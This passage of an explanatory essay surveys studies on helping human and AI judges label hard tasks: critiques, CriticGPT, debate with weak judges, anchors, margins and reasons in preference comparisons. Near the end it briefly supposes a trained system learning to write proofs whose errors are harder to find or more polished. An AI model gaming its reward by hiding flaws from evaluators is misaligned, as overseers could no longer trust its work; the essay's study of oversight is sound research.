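A larger sample suggests that critiques and verdicts are only loosely connected in general. In 804 human reviews that *PRAIB* (2026) analysed, rejected papers had 5.93 weaknesses per review and accepted papers had 5.24. The difference is less than a sixth of the standard deviation between reviews, so the number of weaknesses in a review is a poor guide to whether the paper was accepted. The decision presumably depends on how serious the weaknesses are, and judging that takes more understanding than spotting them. Wang and colleagues propose that the person who writes a critique shouldn't also decide how much it counts. An annotator who can't solve the task could then raise the question about Lemma 9, and someone else, or a proof-checker, could work out whether it invalidates the proof.

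## Judging with the help of critiques

A developer can also show the judge a critique of the answer. The judge still gives a score, a choice or a verdict, but knows where someone else saw a problem. Developers hope that confirming an error is easier than finding it. A graduate student might read all forty pages of Proof B without noticing the problem in Lemma 9. If she reads in a critique that v is the difference between two vectors, and so is zero when they are equal, she can check this in a minute.

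*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from logic. A solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a long formula holds. This can be very hard, but a critique of a wrong solution only has to name one clause that fails, which anyone can check. One bad step is likewise enough to reject a proof, so critiques should help a judge more with rejecting wrong answers than with accepting right ones.

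Critics also report errors that don't exist. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and that a critic finds the error in 80 of the 100 wrong proofs but also objects to 270 correct ones. Only 80 of the 350 objections, or 23%, are real. A judge who ignored the critic and accepted every proof would be right 90% of the time. If she believed every objection, she would reject 270 correct proofs and be right only 71% of the time. If she could tell real objections from false ones with 90% accuracy, she would be right 94.5% of the time. To do better than accepting every proof, she must judge more than 77% of the objections correctly, which is unlikely if she can't follow the proofs.

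### Reviewing summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues trained a model to write critiques of summaries, then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without up to eight critiques from the model. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it.

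The writers of these summaries also judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques people wrote with the model's suggestions and 73% of those written without them, so the suggestions hardly changed the share of invalid critiques. But people wrote more critiques when they had help. The number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

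People judged more strictly with the help of critiques. On summaries written by the model, they found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but many of the extra critiques concerned minor faults, and nobody knew the true scores. If ratings fell uniformly, the drop would not change which of two summaries was rated higher. Saunders and colleagues first tried to have people compare summaries with the model's help, but found that task harder to work with.

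The task wasn't hard, since people could read the original text and needed about ten minutes at most. The researchers also told them to read only as much as necessary, so the critiques may have partly replaced reading.

A model may also recognise a poor answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. The researchers tested this by choosing between two of the model's summaries, using either the model's own scores or people's ratings of how severe the flaws in its critiques were. The scores led to better choices, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. A judge who sees only the critique may therefore miss information that the model's score would provide.

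McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They paid reviewers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write critiques that the reviewers rated highly. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique they wrote. For ChatGPT's own mistakes, reviewers preferred a model's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

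CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, though still more than reviewers without help. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best labels for training.

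Judging a critique was not always easy either. Reviewers agreed more about which critique was better when they had a description of the actual bug, but nobody has such a description on a hard task.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless.

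The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the fourfold difference may not reflect better detection. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, including every bad one, the same 6% of bad answers would make up 24% of the flagged ones, even if no critique changed a reviewer's mind. The comparison can't show whether critiques helped reviewers see errors or only directed them to the answers that had errors. McAleese and colleagues also warn that critics may introduce new biases into the labels while removing old ones.

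### Judging critiques instead of answers

Both of these studies measured the errors that people wrote down, not whether their final verdicts were right. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They gave 32 annotators with bachelor's degrees five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each, with up to 20 minutes per question. An annotator either answered alone or gave what the researchers call a critique, which is her own answer after reading two other people's answers and reasoning. In a further stage, an annotator answered after reading two answers and two critiques of them.

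The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for majority votes that take as much work as judging two critiques, which requires five people: two to answer, two to write critiques and one to make the final judgement.

| Test | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
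| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% and then 91%. With equal effort, the rise was smaller. A vote of five answers reached 82%, a vote of three critiques reached 87%, and judging two critiques reached 91%. On the English test, the last step raised accuracy only from 60.8% to 60.9%. Averaged over the five tests, judging two critiques beat a vote of three critiques by 1.6 points.

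The evidence for reading other people's answers is better. One person who judged two answers after reading the reasoning behind them was right 75.7% of the time on average, while a vote among five people's answers was right 75.8% of the time. Judging therefore gave nearly the same accuracy with three people's work instead of five.

Two of the tests had another round, in which annotators judged two critiques of critiques. Accuracy reached 94% in mathematics and 67% in English, compared with 91% and 63% for votes from the previous round that took the same effort. With 64 questions and an accuracy of 66%, the standard error is √(0.66 × 0.34 / 64), or about 6 points. The differences between rounds are more precise than this because every round used the same questions, but the gains amount to only two or three questions.

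Wen and colleagues conclude that judging a critique is easier than writing one. Annotators were more confident in the later rounds and usually no slower, which is consistent with that conclusion. But an annotator who judged two critiques had also read four people's reasoning, while a vote counts only those people's answers. The experiment had no group that read four separate answers with reasoning, so the benefit may come from seeing more explanations of any kind. Annotators also saw everything in pairs, and the researchers suggest that comparing may account for part of the gain.

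### Answers from a stronger model

The annotators could solve about two-thirds of the school mathematics questions themselves. Wen and colleagues then chose harder mathematics and had Qwen2.5-72B, which did better on it than the annotators, write the answers and critiques. The annotators scored 44% alone, 69% when judging two of the model's answers, 70% when judging two of its critiques, and 66% when judging two of its critiques of critiques.

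An annotator could have made most of the gain from 44% to 69% by copying one of the model's answers without reading it, because those answers were right 63% of the time. The annotators' judgment added the remaining 5 points, which is less than one standard error. After that, the number of questions they got right rose by one and then fell by three.

The researchers repeated this with a smaller model and with an English test, which gives twelve comparisons between the annotators and the outputs they judged. The annotators were more accurate in ten of them, and their average advantage across all twelve was 4.2 points. This suggests that judging the outputs gives more accurate answers than simply accepting them, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share questions and annotators.

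The choice of questions also favoured the method, because the researchers removed every question that the model always or never got right. To see why this matters, suppose that the model has a probability a of answering a question correctly, and that the judge sees two independent answers. Assume that she is right if both answers are right and wrong if both are wrong. If exactly one is right, she picks it with probability c. Her accuracy is then

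a² + 2a(1 − a)c

which exceeds the model's accuracy by

a(1 − a)(2c − 1)

This gain is zero when a is 0 or 1, so leaving those questions out raises the average. On the questions the model never gets right, the judge would have to reject every answer she sees, and these may be the questions where a developer most needs her to object.

Wen and colleagues tested how often AI models reach the right answer when given two wrong ones, on questions they sometimes answered correctly. Qwen2.5-14B did so 1.1% of the time and Gemma2-9B 13.6%. Gemma's rate fell to 4.8% when it judged critiques and 2.7% in the round after that. When one of the two answers was right, Qwen was correct 55.5% of the time and Gemma 42.3%. With c at 0.555, the formula gives a gain of at most 2.8 points, even on questions where the model is right half the time. These were small models, and people may recover from two wrong answers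 more often.

### Help that raises confidence in a wrong answer

A judge who knows that a model is usually right has a reason to follow it even when a critique gives her grounds for doubt. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in this position. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, choosing between two options each time. They then discussed the questions with a chat model whose initial answers were right on three of the four, and could change their own answers. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both options.

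Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but copying the model's initial answers would have given 75%. People who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. But people who read both also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no clear sign that they had become better at telling when it was wrong. General scepticism could make people reject right answers too, although the experiment didn't show this.

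In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those given the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. This is only weak evidence that good critiques don't help, because experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to be useful, and a list of things to check is less direct than a critique that names an error.

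The research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. A reader of Proof B could likewise trust the whole proof a little more after checking each of the first eight lemmas.

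Another ten people did the research without help from a model. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people is a small group, but this is the pattern we would expect if seeing the model's answer pulled everyone's score towards the model's accuracy of 75%. That pull would also make a vote less useful, because people who follow the same model share its mistakes.

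Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment described earlier, in which people with a chat model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some of their success may have come from answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops working once people know nothing the model doesn't. The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because people probably had longer conversations about harder questions.

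### A critic for a weak AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critiques as a source of reward labels, the judgements a developer would use to train a system. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic, saying whether it agreed with the answer and arguing for its view. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

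The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, so both kinds count equally. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right) and recall (the share of answers of that kind that the judge finds). If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

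The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Problems the judge can solve | Gain from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
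| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The puzzle results are encouraging for hard tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles, but the critic still improved its labels by 14 points. A critic can point to a grid that contradicts the proposed rule, and the judge can check that grid without finding the right rule. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is useful for training, because rewarding them teaches the system to produce more.

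Debate made no significant difference in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues give two reasons. First, the critic was no better at recognising correct answers than the judge was when shown only the answer, so its critiques could add little. Second, judges given a critique did less checking of their own and tended to summarise it instead. Both problems occurred together, and there were only five pairings, so we can't tell which mattered more. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

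Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, removing the later rounds of argument left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. A developer could therefore save money by showing the judge one critique instead of a debate. But the researchers tested only the accuracy of the labels and didn't train a system on them. Both tasks also have answers that a program can check, unlike a research plan or a long report.

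In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts and got labels of similar quality. Adding a weaker judge makes more sense if the developer trusts it more than the critic and it can catch a critic that argues for something false. The experiment didn't test whether the judges could do that, because the critics were free to argue for their own verdicts.

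## Adding an anchor, a margin or a reason to a comparison

When an annotator picks Proof A over Proof B, her choice doesn't show whether A is good enough to use, how much better it is, or why she picked it. A developer can also ask her for an anchor (which ties the comparison to an absolute standard), a margin (the size of the difference) or a reason for the choice. But an annotator who can't solve the task may be unable to give any of these reliably.

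### Whether either answer is good enough

Comparisons only rank answers, so they can't reveal that every answer is wrong. Ratings can in principle, but annotators use scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected ratings and comparisons from the same people. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings of three kinds, with five specialists assigned to each kind. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

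| | Comparisons | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of each expert's ranking with the consensus | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Agreement between the experts' full rankings (Kendall's W, maximum 1) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Chance-corrected agreement on the same pairs (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total working time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

The experts made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, so random errors averaged out more in the comparison-based rankings in the first two rows. The third row is a fairer test because the researchers converted the ratings into choices on the same pairs. Comparisons still did better, although the experts already knew the paintings when they compared them.

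The experts used the scale very differently, even though they could look at reference paintings for each score while rating. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of label by taking the order from the comparisons and the level from the ratings. For each kind of painting and each quality, they chose three to six paintings as anchors, picking those scored around 2, 3 or 4 on which the experts disagreed least. They then ran through the comparisons many times, raising a painting's strength when it won and lowering it when it lost. After each pass, they moved each anchor's strength 15% of the way towards the value that matched its rating, so an anchor 200 points too low rose by 30. Finally, they used a curve fitted to the anchors to convert all the strengths to scores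 between 1 and 5.

The anchors hardly changed the order of the paintings, which correlated at about 0.99 with the order from comparisons alone, but they did set the level of the scores. Two methods of fitting the comparisons gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors and 0.28 without. But both methods used the same anchors, so they would have agreed just as well if the anchors had been wrong.

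On a hard task, an anchor chosen because annotators agree on its rating can be seriously misleading. If ten annotators all give the well-written but flawed Proof B a 6 out of 7, it looks like an ideal anchor, and any proof that beats it will score above 6. A developer could avoid ratings by having annotators compare each new proof with reference proofs that specialists have already checked. But an annotator who can't see the flaw in Lemma 9 would still place Proof B above a sound but clumsy reference. Her judgments would be on a fixed scale, but they would still reflect her taste in proofs rather than whether the proofs are correct.

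Researchers also disagree about how much absolute quality matters when a developer trains on comparisons. *AIR* (2025) reports that a model trained on pairs of good answers scored 9.35 points higher overall than one trained on pairs of poor answers with similar score differences. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that quality had little effect when both answers in a pair had the same score, and one of its two models did slightly better after training on pairs of poor answers. Either way, a developer needs an absolute judgement to know whether an answer is safe to use.

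### How much better

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Suppose two versions of a system differ on two tasks. Version 1 writes a correct proof where Version 2 divides by zero, but Version 2 writes a slightly warmer email. Each version wins one comparison. A developer who cares mostly about proofs and another who cares mostly about emails would collect identical labels. A method that uses only these labels must pick the same version for both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them.

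The Bradley–Terry model doesn't solve this problem, although it infers the size of a difference from how often people choose each answer. Nearly everyone would choose accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, but nearly everyone would also choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, so the win rates would be almost the same even though the first difference matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, which is too few to estimate a win rate.

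Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Dollar amounts can be compared across tasks, since an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five worth $1. Some annotators instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement set at 1. Five people produced more than 25,000 of these labels for ordinary chat answers. They never paid any money. They reported informally that each label took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

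The researchers then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone. For pairs held back from training, they compared each model's difference in reward between the two answers with the amount an annotator had stated. The model trained on amounts had a 56% lower mean squared error. This shows that the amounts are predictable and contain information that the choices don't, but not that they are correct, because the researchers measured error against more labels of the same kind. If annotators consistently offered too much for confident prose, a model could achieve a low error by learning to do the same.

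Training on amounts improved some other results. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the model trained on amounts won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on choices. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, as the researchers expected, because this kind of training mostly teaches a model which answers people prefer.

None of this was tested on hard tasks. One of the paper's two sample pairs illustrates a high payment, and its rejected answer was only a spreadsheet error message. An annotator comparing Proofs A and B can only price the differences she notices. She might offer $2 for Proof B's better prose, unaware that its flaw makes the proof worthless.

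Margins could still help if a few annotators notice something the rest miss. Suppose nine annotators value B $2 above A, and one who found an error in B values A $20 above B. The average margin favours A by 20 cents, although a majority vote would choose B. However, one annotator who imagines a serious error in a correct proof could outweigh nine careful readers in the same way.

People's margins also vary over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one "much better" (34 of 46), and in 58.6% of those where they had called one "slightly better". Some of the changes were to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. The participants were judging which answer they would rather receive, which nobody knew better than they did.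 On a hard task, an annotator could consistently and strongly prefer the wrong answer.

Developers can instead use only the order of the margins. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each annotator's choices from strongest to weakest using signals such as response time. Ranking within each annotator keeps a generally slow person from seeming to have generally weak preferences. In simulations, this method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) has an annotator judge which of two preferences is stronger. In its published instructions, the annotator is an AI model. This avoids numbers, but an annotator comparing long proofs would have to read four of them to produce one label.

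A small margin, like an evenly split vote, can mean that two proofs are nearly equal or just hard to tell apart. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, try to separate these cases by training a model on margins and an estimate of how noisy judgements are for each question. They prove that a single pair of answers to a question can't determine that noise, so they estimate it from patterns across many questions. They warn that the estimate may reflect a difficult task, unclear instructions or errors in their own model. Their full method beat standard training in 65% to 68% of comparisons by an AI judge, but it also corrected for answer length, so this result doesn't show how much the margins helped.

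### Why one answer is better

A reason can help when a reward model would otherwise learn to reward the wrong feature of a correctly chosen response. This is a risk because reward models rely on accidental features more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), such features had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, studied simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In one task the larger cube was always red during training, so a reward model could get every choice right from colour alone. To prevent this, the researchers added the reason "the cube is larger" to the choices.

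Their method represents each robot action as a list of numbers, φ, and the text of the reason as another list of the same length, ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

φ<sub>reason</sub> = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ<sub>rest</sub> = φ − φ<sub>reason</sub>

Training pushes the first part's contribution to the reward towards predicting the annotator's choice through the Bradley–Terry formula. The stricter of two versions also pushes the remainder's contribution to be equal for both actions. If size is the reason, colour should then not affect which action gets the higher reward.

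The table shows how often reward models trained on two tasks picked the right action, before and after the researchers swapped the colours.

| Training labels | Picking up, same colours | Picking up, swapped | Placing, same colours | Placing, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices only | 95% | 60% | 100% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons | 99% | 82% | 100% | 94% |

Adding reasons made little difference until the colours changed. A simpler method, which added the reasons as an extra training target without restricting the remainder, reached only 62% on the picking-up task with swapped colours. The full method still reached 78% on that task with reasons for a quarter of the pairs, so annotators may not need to explain every choice. But with four training tasks, the strict version did worse than choices alone on pulling the larger cube (86% against 91%).

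A program generated all these reasons, and they were always true. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. A false or incomplete reason could do more harm here than no reason. If an annotator correctly prefers Proof A but gives its clearer notation as the reason, the strict version would train the reward model to reward clearer notation and to treat the proofs as equal in everything else, including validity.

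An annotator who can't check the proofs is quite likely to give such a reason, because she can judge notation. She may also choose B on a vague impression and then give a respectable reason, such as "the argument is more complete". AI judges can have a similar problem. *R-Align* (2026) describes cases in which a judge picks the right answer but justifies it with unsound reasoning.

Another approach lets annotators limit their judgement to what they can see. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had people name qualities in their own words, such as speed or carefulness, and choose the better of two robot videos on each. For a task of moving toast to a plate, annotators made about 1,477 choices on 295 pairs of videos, using 41 labels. Each choice took about half as long as an overall preference, but annotators made about five per pair,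 so they spent longer on each pair.

On four real robot tasks, this feedback improved results by an average of 38 percentage points over the next best method. The advantage was smaller in one simulated task, rearranging objects, where the success rate was 84%, compared with 79% for the same number of overall preferences. An annotator comparing the two proofs could prefer B for clarity and leave validity blank. This would be more honest than an overall choice, but the developer would still have no label for validity. The robot annotators didn't have this problem because they could see whether the toast fell.

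For text, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that matter and write pairs of answers that differ in only one of them. It also adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant features and labels them as ties. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose by up to 5.4%. To write pairs that differ only in whether a hard proof is valid, the language model would have to identify which changes make the proof invalid.

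The experiments that come closest to testing these additions on hard tasks used AI judges. An anchor requires judging each answer on its own, and one weak judge, gemma-3-27b-it, accepted nearly every answer when it did this. Critiques from a stronger model, which understood the task better than the judges did, improved some weak judges' labels. Neither result shows that a weak judge can supply good margins or reasons of its own.

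### One scheme for the two proofs

A developer could combine these additions in a form with four questions. The table shows how two people might fill it in, one who can't check the proofs and a graduate student who can.

| Question | Annotator who can't check | Graduate student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which proof is better? | B | A |
| Is neither proof acceptable? | Can't tell | No, A is acceptable |
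| What is wrong, and where? | Nothing found | Proof B, Lemma 9 divides by the length of v, which can be zero |
| How confident are you in your choice? | 70% | 90% |

The second question is separate from the first because one unacceptable proof can still be better than another. It needs a "can't tell" option. Without one, an annotator who found no error would probably answer "no", and the developer would count that as approval.

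Confidence is different from a margin, since someone can be sure that one proof is slightly better. If annotators don't report their confidence, a reluctant guess looks the same as a firm judgement. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes this point about moral choices, where a person may be torn between two options or may think the difference too small to matter. A confidence rating doesn't distinguish these two cases, but it does show that the choice was doubtful.

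The developer shouldn't simply add up the confidence levels. Suppose nine annotators choose B with 70% confidence and the student chooses A with 90%. If these figures were accurate and the errors independent, each choice of B would add ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log-odds that B is better, and the student's choice would subtract ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The total would be 5.4, or a 99.6% chance that B is better. The calculation fails because the nine annotators made the same mistake for the same reason.

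The student's objection can correct this because someone else can check it. A specialist or a proof-checker needs to check only Lemma 9, and if the objection is right, it should override all nine votes. If it is wrong, the developer can discard it and keep the student's choice.

Most of the work is reading, which all four questions require. Checking objections adds to it, and the scheme can't help if nobody notices the problem in Lemma 9. An empty objection field means only that the annotator found nothing, so the developer shouldn't reward the system for a blank field. Such a reward could train the system to write proofs whose errors are harder to find.

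### Testing a format on solved problems

The format that is most accurate on problems with known answers may not be the most accurate on unsolved ones, partly because annotators can see more on easier problems. Comparing helped people a great deal with distances between cities, which they roughly knew, but very little with spelling mistakes they didn't notice.

The format that works best in the pilot can work worst on the unsolved problems. Suppose annotators can't check validity and rely on polish. They pick the more polished proof 90% of the time when comparing, because they see the two styles side by side, and 70% of the time when scoring. Suppose also that the better proof is the more polished one in 80% of pairs in the pilot but only 30% on the unsolved problems. Annotators then pick the better proof more often by comparing than by scoring in the pilot (74% against 62%), but less often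 on the unsolved problems (34% against 42%).

| | Accuracy when comparing | Accuracy when scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot on solved problems | 74% | 62% |
| Unsolved problems | 34% | 42% |

The pilot would lead the developer to choose comparisons, even though they do worse on the problems that matter. Similarly, in the robot experiment, reward models that had learned to rely on colour looked nearly perfect until the colours changed. Training itself can cause such a change if it teaches a system to make its wrong proofs look more polished.

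Calibration measured on solved problems also may not carry over to tasks the annotators cannot solve. If annotators are right in 90% of the cases where they report 90% confidence, this is evidence only about the errors they know how to look for. The pilot may contain few pairs in which both answers are wrong, so it would barely test the "neither is acceptable" question. An AI judge may have seen the solutions to the pilot problems in training, which would inflate its accuracy in the pilot.

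A developer can make the pilot more realistic by choosing problems that specialists can solve but the annotators can't, and by including pairs in which the worse answer is better written. Annotators can also label answers to open problems, and the developer can score those labels once specialists or a proof-checker settle which answers are correct. But the problems settled first are probably easier to check, so the scores may overstate how well a format works on the rest.
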